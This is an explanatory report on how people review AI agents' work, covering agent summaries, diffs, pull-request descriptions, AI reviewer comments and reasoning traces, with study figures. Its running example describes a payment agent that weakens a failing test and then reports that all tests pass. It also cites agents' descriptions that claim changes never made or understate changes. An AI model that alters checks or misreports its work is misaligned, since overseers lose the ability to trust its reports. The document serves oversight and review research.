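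A summary can reasonably change the emphasis of its source. In one product review from the study, a customer praises a tablet's apps and wallpaper, complains about its storage and says they are returning it. The labelling model classified the review as neutral and its summary as negative, but negative seems a fair description of a customer who is returning the product. A peer reviewer raised the general concern that Alessa and colleagues might be counting reasonable editing as bias, and noted that they had no human-written summaries for comparison.

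Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, compared AI systems with people, using 15,499 one-sentence summaries that 27 AI systems wrote of BBC news articles. They counted a summary as "framed" if it pushed one interpretation of events, for example through loaded words, blame or selective emphasis. In one case, the human summary said that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. One AI system's summary described "a growing scandal" instead. Both summaries could fit the facts, so a check for factual errors might pass either one.

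Three language models voted on whether each summary was framed. Experts then labelled 320 of the AI summaries. They agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" votes, and judged that 16.3% of the summaries voted "not framed" were framed after all. If the models vote that a share p of summaries is framed, the corrected estimate is therefore

framing rate = 0.778p + 0.163(1 − p)

By this estimate, people framed about 53% of their summaries of political news and 31% of those about health and science. Nearly all the more capable AI systems framed political news more often than people did, and many also framed health and science news more often. The comparison assumes that the voting models make the same errors on human writing as on AI writing, which Pastorino and Moosavi did not test. They also used older systems, such as GPT-4. Systems trained further on the BBC summaries framed less often, which suggests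 that training can reduce framing.

### Decisions made from summaries

Alessa and colleagues also tested whether a change of tone affects what people decide. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. This is a difference of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 60%, though the university describes it as "32% more likely". People were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary.

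The researchers used only summaries that had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review positive, so the experiment shows how much damage a bad summary can do but not the effect of a typical one. The shoppers also couldn't check the summary against the original review.

In another experiment, people could see the source material. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) compared mock search results with and without an AI summary. The summaries influenced readers' attitudes, although the researchers had generated them only from headlines and snippets that everyone could see. Reading times did not differ significantly. A summary can therefore affect a judgement without adding information, even when the reader can see the original.

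Readers don't always accept what they read in a summary. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, a pilot study of AI summaries for chart review, some physicians ignored the summaries altogether after noticing what seemed to be small errors. Physicians did not complete a questionnaire about the patients significantly faster with the summaries, yet 87.5% said the summaries would speed up the work. A team that adopts summaries to save time should therefore measure how long reviews take instead of asking reviewers whether they feel faster.

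These experiments studied shoppers and search users forming opinions, not reviewers looking for faults in an agent's work. A reviewer who expects errors may read more critically. But the experiments show that tone and the selection of information can change a decision, which is reason enough not to approve important work from a summary alone.

### Checking a summary claim by claim

A reviewer who has both the summary and the log can start by separating claims about actions from claims about outcomes. "I edited the fee code" is an action claim, and a log entry can confirm it directly. "The rounding error is fixed" is an outcome claim, and confirming it takes a suitable check, because an edit shows only that the agent tried to fix the error. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich classed 63% of the claims in their study as action claims and 32% as outcome claims. The other 5% were statements about what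 the agent had not done.

For each outcome, the reviewer should ask which logged action checked it. Sometimes there is none, as when the agent searched the test files without running them. In other cases the agent did run a check, but the check did not establish the claim. The examples below come from Yang and colleagues:

| Claim | Check in the log | Why it was not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The code is "all clean" | A code checker ran on 236 files | The agent had filtered the output, which hid any errors |
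| A plugin should start normally | It started in a test with a simulated service | The test did not use the real service, and the plugin hung when the user tried it |
| A new version is "deployed and healthy" | The live service passed a health check | The check was of the previous version |

The reviewer therefore also needs to know which version the agent checked, under what conditions, and whether the log contains the full result. Software can do some of this checking. Yang and colleagues built an automatic checker that found 87% of the unsupported claims in their sample, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unsupported.

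In the payment run, a reviewer who checks the claim "All tests pass" finds entry 34, a real test run on the final code. The reviewer must then ask whether the agent had changed any of the tests, which leads to entry 33. Otherwise, the log would seem to confirm the report.

Checking a report's claims can't reveal what it leaves out, so the reviewer also has to start from the original request and work out what a complete fix would involve. The shop wanted correct fees, so refunds should be correct too, but the report doesn't cover refunds. The reviewer can also search the log for actions that any report should include, such as edits to tests or commands that are hard to undo. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, only 1,148 of 355,942 actions looked like irreversible commands, such as forced pushes or the deletion of whole folders. There was about one for every five sessions,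 which is few enough for a reviewer to read them all.

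## Reviewing code from a diff and its description

A diff shows reviewers what an agent changed, so they don't have to rely on the agent's account of its changes. Review tools such as GitHub also show a few unchanged lines around each change. They usually list the files alphabetically, next to a description that the agent often writes.

### What a diff leaves out

Suppose the shop asks its agent for two more changes. The fee function should return dollars instead of cents, and the refund rule should move into the file for refunds. The agent produces this invented diff, in which a minus sign marks a deleted line and a plus sign an added one:

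```
checkout.py
- show_price(order_fee(order) / 100)
+ show_price(order_fee(order))
- def can_refund(order):
-     return order.age_in_days <= 30

fees.py
  def order_fee(order):
-     return round(order.total * 0.10)
+     return round(order.total * 0.10) / 100

refunds.py
+ def can_refund(order):
+     return order.age_in_days < 30
```

The change has three faults, although every line looks reasonable. The first is in a file outside the diff. The program that prints invoices also calls `order_fee` and still divides the result by 100, so a fee of $0.35 now appears as $0.00. A reviewer would have to search the rest of the project to find this fault.

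The refund rule also changed when it moved to the new file. Customers could once return an order on day 30, but `<=` has become `<`, so now they can't. The diff shows the old line as a deletion in one file and the new line as an addition in another, so the reviewer has to remember the old line while reading the new one, which is hard in a long function. Git, the program that produces most diffs, can colour moved lines differently from new ones, which makes an altered line in a long moved passage easier to spot.

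Finally, the agent added no test for an order that is exactly 30 days old. Such a test would have exposed the altered rule, but no line in the diff shows that it is missing. A reviewer who thinks to check the list of files can see that no test file changed.

Defects spread over several parts of the code seem to demand more of a reviewer's memory. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which reviewers with more working memory were better at finding such defects. Working memory was only weakly related to finding other defects.

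### Files near the end of the list

Fregnan and colleagues also studied whether the order of files affects what reviewers notice, using 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub. In the 26,685 where people had commented on the code, files near the top of the list received more comments than files further down. The rank correlation between position and number of comments was −0.20, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that comments always decrease down the list. The pattern remained after the researchers allowed for the size of each file's changes, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test. Test files received fewer comments regardless of position. The payment agent's loosened test was easy to overlook both because it was in a test file and because that file was at the end of the list.

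A reviewer may point out a recurring problem only once, so fewer comments further down don't necessarily mean less attention. To measure detection directly, the researchers had 106 participants, 72 of them software developers, review a change to five short files. They planted one defect in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for about half the participants. One defect denied customers at membership level 2 a discount that the documentation promised them. The other, a missing `break` statement, doubled the UK shipping charge.

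| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Doubled shipping charge | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Fregnan and colleagues report that the odds of finding the missing discount were 64% lower when its file came last than when it came first. Odds are the number of people who found the defect divided by the number who didn't, which was 34/22 (1.55) with the file first and 18/32 (0.56) with it last. The share of people who found the defect fell by only 41%, from 61% to 36%. *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026) confuses odds with probability when it says developers were 64% less likely to detect defects in the last file.

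The same drop in odds can change the share of reviewers who find a defect by very different amounts, depending on the defect. In an invented example, 90% of reviewers find an obvious defect when it is in the first file, so the odds of finding it are 90/10, or 9. Lowering those odds by 64% gives about 3.2, so 76% would still find it in the last file. For a subtle defect that only 10% find in the first file, the same reduction would leave about 4%.

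For the doubled shipping charge, the difference between first and last place was small enough to be chance. But it ran in the same direction and the groups were small, so position may still affect such defects. For both defects combined, participants found the defect in 60 of 106 cases when it was in the first file and in 42 of 106 when it was in the last. They also had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average, compared with 6.1 for the last. Yet about three-quarters said that position had not affected whether they found each defect.

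Later studies confirm that files further down the list get fewer comments, though the relationship is weak. Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, found a correlation of −0.12 between a file's position and its number of comments in reviews of IntelliJ IDEA, a commercial programming tool. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, used 330,343 pull requests to test whether a file's position affected the quality of the finished code. They counted a file as having a hidden bug if the next pull request to change it included a bug fix to that file. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first place had a hidden bug, compared with 61.5% of files in thirtieth place.

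This is weak evidence that a file's position in a review causes reviewers to miss bugs. The researchers identified bug fixes by words such as "fix", "error" and "fail" in developers' notes, and a later fix may be for a bug introduced after the review. Their measure labels more than half of all files as buggy, so it probably counts a lot of ordinary maintenance as bug fixes. Also, only very large changes have a thirtieth file, and these may differ from smaller changes in other ways.

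The number of files in a change also seems to affect whether reviewers comment on each one. Rahman and colleagues found that each additional file lowered the odds of any one file receiving a comment by about 8.7%. Reviewers may also be commenting less in general. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked open-source AI projects and found that human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen for both AI-assisted and other changes.

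### Changing the order or splitting the change

Many reviewers already depart from alphabetical file order. In *Not One to Rule Them All*, Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues (2025) examined 23,241 pull requests and found that in 44.6% of them, the reviewer's comments moved back up the file list at least once. Some of these reviewers started with the largest change, others with the tests or the files that best matched the description. No single rule explained most of the departures. Reviewers kept closer to alphabetical order in larger reviews, perhaps because they had no better plan.

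Bouraffa and colleagues also describe two experiments with other file orders. In one, software moved the files most likely to need attention to the top, and 29 experienced reviewers left 23% more comments than with the usual order. In the other, which had 93 developers, those who read the tests first found proportionally more of the defects in the tests and no fewer of the defects in the main code. For a team worried about loosened tests, reading the tests first looks like an easy precaution. But some file must come last, so a new order helps only if it puts the riskier files first.

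Another option is to give reviewers less to read at once. An agent's pull request may combine unrelated work, as the invented diff does with its new currency unit and relocated refund rule. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019), 28 professional developers and students reviewed about 100 changed lines in a small computer game. The change added behaviour for one enemy, reorganised the code for all enemies, and contained three planted defects. Half the reviewers received the change as one pull request, and the other half received it as two.

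| | One combined request | Two separate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, of 42 possible | 20 | 17 |
| Wrong reports of defects | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14 minutes | 13 minutes |

Only the difference in wrong reports was statistically significant. One reviewer of the combined request objected that only one class used a method, when several others used it too. Reviewers of the separate requests looked at the surrounding code more often, which may be how they avoided such mistakes. They did not find more defects, but with 14 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. di Biase and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants did better at review tasks when changes were separated, and took a similar amount of time.

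Splitting therefore seems worth doing to reduce false alarms, even if it doesn't help reviewers catch more faults. But if different people review the parts, they could miss a fault that arises only when two changes combine.

### When the description doesn't match the code

A description can direct a reviewer to the right part of a diff, or it can give a false account of it. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, checked the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents. They gave each a score from 0 to 1:

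score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The first term, scope, measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of changed code. The second measures whether the agent changed the types of file it mentions, such as tests. The third measures whether the wording suits the kind of task, such as a bug fix. The 406 pull requests (1.7%) that scored below 0.61 counted as clear mismatches.

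The score is crude. When two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand, they agreed with only 74% of the mismatches that the score had flagged, and the score had flagged only 55% of the mismatches they found. The score would probably not flag the payment agent's report, which mentions tests and accompanies a diff with a changed test file, because it doesn't measure whether the agent made the test weaker.

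The researchers then sorted 432 partly or clearly mismatched descriptions by type. In 45.4% the agent claimed changes it had not made, and in 22.0% it understated how much it had changed. Another 18.8% were placeholders or generic text. Understatement is more dangerous for a reviewer who relies on the description, because the reviewer can easily check whether a claimed change is in the diff.

Developers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests whose descriptions clearly mismatched the code and 80.0% of the rest. Most of this gap comes from one agent, GitHub Copilot, so it doesn't show that reviewers usually catch a false description. Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched requests, and developers accepted only 3.4% of those. Without Copilot, developers accepted about 62% of the mismatched requests and 82% of the others.

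Many of the rejected requests may have been unfinished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty, and to look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) or phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". If an agent announces a plan and then stops, the description will describe changes that don't exist. A developer will close the request because it contains no useful code, even if they don't notice that the description is false.

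The mismatched requests also received fewer reviews and comments on average than the others, which we wouldn't expect if reviewers were catching and challenging false descriptions. Mismatch was still associated with rejection after the researchers adjusted for the agent, task type and size of the change. But those adjustments can't separate the effect of a bad description from that of bad or incomplete code. A better test would randomly attach an accurate or a false description to the same diff and ask reviewers what was wrong.

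Other evidence suggests that agents' descriptions are usually about as good as people's. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared the descriptions and diffs of 24,014 merged pull requests from agents and 5,081 from people. The agents' descriptions matched their diffs slightly better on four measures of similarity in wording or meaning. But the study left out rejected requests, where Gong and colleagues found most of the mismatches. Measures of overall similarity are also unlikely to register the omission of one important line.

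A clear layout may help reviewers work faster, but the evidence for that is weak too. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida et al., 2026) found that pull requests whose descriptions had more headings and lists received faster responses and decisions. But only one of the five agents, OpenAI's Codex, used many headings and lists. Half of its completed requests were closed or merged within just over a minute, compared with 13 hours for Copilot, and a minute is hardly enough time to review code carefully. The speed may have other causes, since Codex made smaller changes and its users may have inspected the work before the pull request was opened. Even if layout does speed up decisions, it does not necessarily improve them.

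### Defects that pass the tests

Code can pass every test and still be wrong, as in the payment run. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people oversee a coding agent when this can happen. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills use the agent for six short tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the automatic checks, and in two it had a *silent defect*, an error that the checks did not catch. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

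Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The rate varied greatly by task. Nine of 12 people fixed a billing program that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that merged back-to-back classes because the agent had written `<=` instead of `<`. The average over six tasks is therefore a poor predictor of how often people would catch other defects.

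Participants had the complete function in front of them, along with the requirements, so they could have found every defect. The records of what they did show where they went wrong:

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
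| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

If recognising a defect counts as catching it, the catch rate rises to 32 of 71, or 45%. Most of the other participants checked the code, but not in a way that could expose the defect. In the billing task, rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero.

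In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, people rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were slightly more confident about the timetable task, where one in 12 succeeded, than about a task that half of them got right. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether code needs another look. Time spent was a better guide. People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they didn't, but part of that difference may be the time it took to make the repair.

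After three tasks, participants learned how well their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they recognised defects more often. Practice and the discovery that the tasks contained traps may each explain some of the improvement. A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it may be unreliable.

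The results may not apply directly to code review. Participants worked with single functions in an editor instead of diffs from a large project, and most rated their Python skills as intermediate. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, so experienced reviewers might do better. But they would also have more code to read, and some faults would lie outside the diff.

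### Comments from AI reviewers

Developers increasingly read a diff with an AI reviewer's comments beside it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 57% of 1,202 survey respondents said they used such comments to understand a pull request or guide their attention. The comments should help when they point to the worst faults, but they could also draw attention away from the rest of the code.

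In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review small programs containing planted faults. Some reviews started from scratch, and others started from comments by ChatGPT (GPT-4). For a third set, the researchers wrote comments identifying every planted fault and presented the comments as AI-generated.

Developers who started from ChatGPT's comments mostly focused on the lines it had pointed out. Across 24 reviews they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 in the 24 reviews without help. They reported more problems overall, but the extra ones were mostly minor. ChatGPT's comments covered 42% of the planted faults on average, yet the typical final review covered 50%, the same as without help. The developers seem to have searched less, since they would have reached about 71% if they had kept all of ChatGPT's correct findings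 and found half of the remaining faults themselves.

The comments didn't save time either, because developers had to check them against the code. Even developers given the complete set, most of whom reported every planted fault, saved no time. Today's AI reviewers are much better than GPT-4, so they should miss fewer faults, but the faults they do miss may be the ones that people are now least likely to look for.

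A comment does not always narrow a reviewer's search. Fregnan and colleagues describe an experiment in which a comment about one bug didn't make reviewers overlook other kinds of bugs, and reminded them of a kind they seldom looked for. The comment may have worked as a hint, which a full review might not do because it can make the job look finished.

Labelling code as AI-written may also slow a review without making it more thorough. In the eye-tracking experiment *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), reviewers spent more time on the same passages when a note said an AI had written them, but did not examine them more closely.

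Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's comments only after the reviewer has submitted their own. The reviewer would search the whole diff without knowing where the AI had commented, and could afterwards add any faults the AI had found. They did not test this, and it would probably take longer, so it makes most sense for changes where a missed fault would have serious consequences.

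## Reading a model's written reasoning

A diff shows what an agent changed but not why. In the payment run, the agent's reason for loosening the test appears only in the reasoning trace, where it dismisses the failure as "only a cent of rounding". A reviewer who reads that sentence can see both the mistake and the thinking behind it. But many reviewers never receive the raw trace, and those who do may overlook the mistake.

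### Traces, summaries and explanations

Products may use the word "reasoning" for three different texts. A raw trace is the model's original working. A summary is a shorter version of the trace. A post-hoc explanation is an argument for the answer that a model writes once the answer exists, perhaps without having seen the trace. For the loosened test, they might look like this:

| Text | Possible wording |
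|---|---|
| Raw trace | "The refund test gets 36 and expects 35. That is only a cent of rounding. I'll allow a difference of 1 and rerun." |
| Summary | "Resolved a small rounding difference in the refund test." |
| Post-hoc explanation | "Tests of money amounts should tolerate rounding, so the new check is more reliable." |

Only the raw trace contains the wrong amount. The summary omits it, much as the agent's self-report omits the change to the test. The explanation gives a principle that many programmers would accept, but there is no evidence that the model used it when editing the file.

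OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries of their models' reasoning traces (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*). Developers who connect to these models also get summaries, so Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) left GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash out of their comparison of traces in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. Raw traces are easier to get from models with downloadable weights, such as Kimi K2 Thinking and gpt-oss-120b. Newer models have since replaced many of the models named here, so a team should check what its own provider returns.

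### Which errors readers notice

People find some errors in written reasoning much more easily than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one item each: a picture and short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers started with sound reasoning and, in some items, removed an important step, made one step contradict another, or added a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

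| Reasoning | Share of readers who reported an error | d' |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 |
| Omitted step | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| No planted error | 15.5% | |

The d' values were calculated for this report from the published percentages, using 15.5% as the false alarm rate. By this measure, readers were half as good at recognising omissions as contradictions. A missing step, like an omission from a summary, leaves nothing on the page that looks wrong. Omissions were also the most common error an AI judge found in unaltered reasoning from six models.

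Some of the missed omissions may be harmless. Readers can supply an obvious step without noticing, and Park and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the low rate. But readers can also supply a false step. The payment agent's trace goes straight from "only a cent of rounding" to loosening the test, without stating the assumption that the refund code was correct. A reader who fills in that assumption will accept the edit.

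Readers who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as readers who were shown sound reasoning. Their average trust ratings were 3.12 and 3.23 out of 7, compared with 1.99 for readers who spotted an error.

Many readers also seem to have used the verdict as a clue to the reasoning. Half of the verdicts disagreed with the label in the collection the situations came from. With these "wrong" verdicts, reports of an error rose from 55% to 82% for contradictions, from 31% to 48% for omissions, and from 4% to 27% for reasoning with no planted error. The d' for contradictions fell from 1.88 to 1.53, so a verdict that looked wrong made people more likely to report an error but no better at recognising one. That isn't unreasonable, since a wrong conclusion is some evidence of a bad argument. The danger for a reviewer is that a welcome result, such as "all tests pass", will make the reasoning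 seem sound.

Park and colleagues also varied the wording. They added words such as "perhaps" to some items and "definitely" to others:

| Wording | Share of readers who reported an error | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 2.70 |

A confident tone therefore lowered detection, most of all for omissions, but left trust unchanged. It may not have made people worse at recognising errors. The three rates average 46%, close to the 48% average for all four kinds of reasoning and well below the 58% average for the three faulty kinds, so they seem to include the sound items. If so, confident wording may just have made readers report fewer errors of any kind.

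AI checkers had similar trouble with omissions. Six models examined the same reasoning and caught 70–94% of the contradictions but only 30–68% of the omissions. The instructions they received made a large difference:

| Instruction to the AI checker | Omissions caught | False alarms | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for errors in general | 31% | 20% | 0.35 |
| Look for listed types of error | 79% | 20% | 1.65 |
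| Look specifically for omissions | 90% | 50% | 1.28 |

Giving the checker a list of error types made it much better at recognising omissions. Asking only about omissions raised the catch rate further, but the checker also flagged half of the sound reasoning. Park and colleagues didn't test whether such a list would help people too. A team could easily try one, provided it counts false alarms.

### Judging an answer with and without a trace

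Palod and colleagues tested how well people judge whether an AI's answer is right, which is a slightly different task from finding a flaw in its argument. Their 125 participants had finished high school. Each saw eight problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. An AI had got four right and four wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. The problems were meant to be too hard for participants to solve, but easy enough that they could follow an explanation.

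The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw either the raw trace from the model DeepSeek R1, a summary of it, a post-hoc argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer.

The figures from Palod and colleagues support only part of what they conclude. They say that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, because both raise acceptance of right and wrong answers alike. They describe arguments for and against an answer as the only format that really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

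They report *precision*, the share of accepted answers that were right, and *recall*, the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half of the answers were right, these two figures are enough to work out how often people rejected wrong answers (catches) and right ones (false alarms):

false alarm rate = 1 − recall

catch rate = 1 − recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For example, people who saw the raw trace accepted 76 of every 100 right answers, so their false alarm rate was 24%. Those 76 made up 57.9% of all the answers they accepted. They must therefore have accepted 76 / 0.579, or about 131 answers, of which 55 were wrong. That leaves 45 of every 100 wrong answers that they rejected. The same calculation for each group gives:

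| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 39% | 0.2 |
| Raw trace | 45% | 24% | 0.6 |
| Summary of the trace | 48% | 35% | 0.3 |
| Argument for the answer | 42% | 25% | 0.5 |
| Arguments for and against | 53% | 32% | 0.5 |

Rates that the researchers counted directly differ from these by less than two percentage points.

The raw trace helped people accept right answers but made almost no difference to how many wrong ones they caught. People who saw the trace judged about 60% of the answers correctly, the same as those who saw arguments for and against. People who saw a one-sided argument rejected fewer answers, both right and wrong, so the claim that an explanation persuades regardless of correctness fits the one-sided argument better than the trace.

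Whether the trace is useful depends on which matters more, rejecting right answers or accepting wrong ones. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and these rates carry over. With the trace, reviewers would reject 216 right answers instead of 351, but accept 55 wrong ones instead of 53. The trace would save a lot of needless rework, but it would not reduce the number of wrong answers accepted.

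All of these differences are uncertain. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so each catch rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about 36% to 56% for people who saw only the answer, and 43% to 63% for those who saw arguments for and against. The real margins may be wider, because each person judged several answers and some people are more trusting than others.

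The paper's significance tests compare every other format with the arguments for and against. None of them compares the trace with the answer alone, which is the comparison that would show whether a trace helps. Two of the tests on people's judgements reached the usual threshold of 0.05:

- People who saw only the answer were less accurate overall than those who saw both sides (p = 0.032).
- People who saw a one-sided argument were more likely to accept wrong answers than those who saw both sides (p = 0.017).

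Neither result would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the paper's 15 comparisons. In a simpler analysis, the estimated gain in accuracy from seeing both sides rather than the answer alone was 7.3 percentage points, but the interval ran from −2.6 to 17.0, so there may have been no gain. When the answer was wrong, people who saw both sides did not do significantly better than those who saw the trace, the summary or nothing.

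A rough calculation can fill in the missing comparison. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points over the answer alone. Treating every judgement as independent gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 28 points, though the true interval may be wider. The trace therefore probably helped people recognise right answers. For wrong answers, the best estimate is no effect, but a benefit or harm of 10 points would also fit the data.

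Presenting both sides remains promising because it had the highest catch rate in the study. But the arguments against an answer may not identify a real fault. For one correctly solved integral, they described mistakes someone could make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but none that were in the solution. Text like this might make people more cautious without showing them where to look. Debate between AI systems extends the two-sided format by letting each side respond to the other.

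Participants' impressions of the trace were a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. In 57% of cases, they said the trace helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, the lowest share for any format, compared with 83% for the one-sided argument. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they did not, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Finding a trace unhelpful may have been a useful warning, since most of those answers were wrong.

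The experiment was deliberately hard, and people who can check an answer independently may need the trace less. Among participants who said they knew the solution immediately, those who saw only the answer were the most accurate, at 80%, compared with 64% for those who also saw the trace. These subgroups were small. A code reviewer can also run the program, which would catch many errors they could not find by reading.

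### Reasoning that is hard to follow

Reasoning that works well for a model can be hard for people to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models to answer questions about which events in a passage happened at the same time. They compared four kinds of training text: raw traces from DeepSeek R1, summaries of those traces, explanations based on them, and short correct traces that a program assembled from the relevant facts. Three of the four models performed best when trained on the raw traces. The program's traces were among the least useful for training.

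People had the opposite preference. The researchers asked 100 people to rate five examples, with 25 people for each kind of text:

| Text | "I could follow each step" (1–5, higher is better) | Mental demand (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summary of the trace | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanation of the trace | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Program's trace | 4.84 | 2.31 |

This evidence shows how comfortable people were with the text, not how well they could detect errors, because nobody had to find one. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw summaries were slightly less accurate at judging answers than people who saw raw traces, although they more often called what they saw helpful. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to assume that easier text is better for review.

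Interviews in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) suggest that users find long traces tiring because they are repetitive and poorly organised, and because it is easy to lose the thread when a model goes back to correct an earlier step. To find errors, some users checked the initial plan, while others looked for key assumptions or for passages where the model kept repeating itself. Several turned to a web search or their own knowledge instead of relying on the trace. Two reviewers who have both read the reasoning may therefore have checked quite different things.

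A trace can also be hard to follow because a strong model skipped steps that a weaker reader needs. Roytburg and colleagues measured this by giving two small models the beginning of a stronger model's trace and asking them to finish the problem. They repeated this with longer and longer portions of the trace and averaged the results. If a small model answered correctly 20% of the time after a quarter of the trace, 40% after half, 60% after three quarters and 80% at the end, the trace would score 50%. A high score means that the written steps help a weaker model.

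The researchers collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. They report that the most accurate models tend to write the least useful traces, though the correlation is only moderate (−0.39). The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, ranked 11th of 12 for usefulness. But Kimi K2 Thinking, which was among the four most accurate, ranked first, and DeepSeek R1, about as accurate as Kimi, ranked third. Greater ability therefore doesn't have to make a model's reasoning less useful to others.

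Roytburg and colleagues then asked small models to judge whether whole traces were right or wrong. The small models' objections on mathematics were much more often correct when the traces came from models that had scored well for usefulness. The correlation was 0.90 for errors the researchers inserted and 0.87 for errors made by the models that wrote the traces. On graduate science questions, the link disappeared or reversed once the researchers controlled for trace length. A reader can check a line of algebra against the line before it, but checking a claim about chemistry may require knowledge that the trace doesn't supply.

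These results may not carry over to people. Longer traces were generally more useful to the small models, whereas people complain about length. A small model can easily process thousands of words, but a trace with enough steps for a human reviewer to check can be too long for them to read.

### Reasoning rewritten for people to check

One possible solution is to have the model organise its reasoning for the reader. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) tested this with school-level mathematics problems. The model divided its solution into self-contained steps, each with a goal, its assumptions and a result. Readers could click on a step to see which earlier ones it depended on. This should reduce how much readers have to remember, much as the coffee cups in Zhang and Norman's puzzle did by physically enforcing the rules.

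After exclusions, 37 people used the new format and 43 read ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Each judged two right and two wrong solutions and could suggest corrections.

| Measure | New format | Ordinary reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1–7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1–7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| People who recognised at least one wrong solution | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |

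The new format scored significantly higher for ease of use and usefulness, but Schröppel found no significant difference in how accurately people judged solutions. The accuracy measure combines right and wrong solutions, so it does not show how many errors people caught.

The published figures put limits on the share of wrong solutions each group caught. Only 13 users of the new format recognised a wrong solution, and each of them saw two, so the group caught at most 26 of its 74 wrong solutions, or 35%. Readers of ordinary reasoning judged 68% of all solutions correctly. Half the solutions were right, so accepting all of those would account for at most 50 of the 68 percentage points. At least 18 points must therefore have come from wrong solutions, which means these readers caught at least 36% of the wrong solutions they saw. The new format probably lowered the catch rate in this sample,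 although the groups were small. The two groups also saw separately generated solutions, so the errors may not have been equally hard to spot.

Length may explain the disappointing result. Repeating the context in each step made the steps easier to understand on their own, but made the solutions about three times as long. The problems may also have been too simple to need so much structure.

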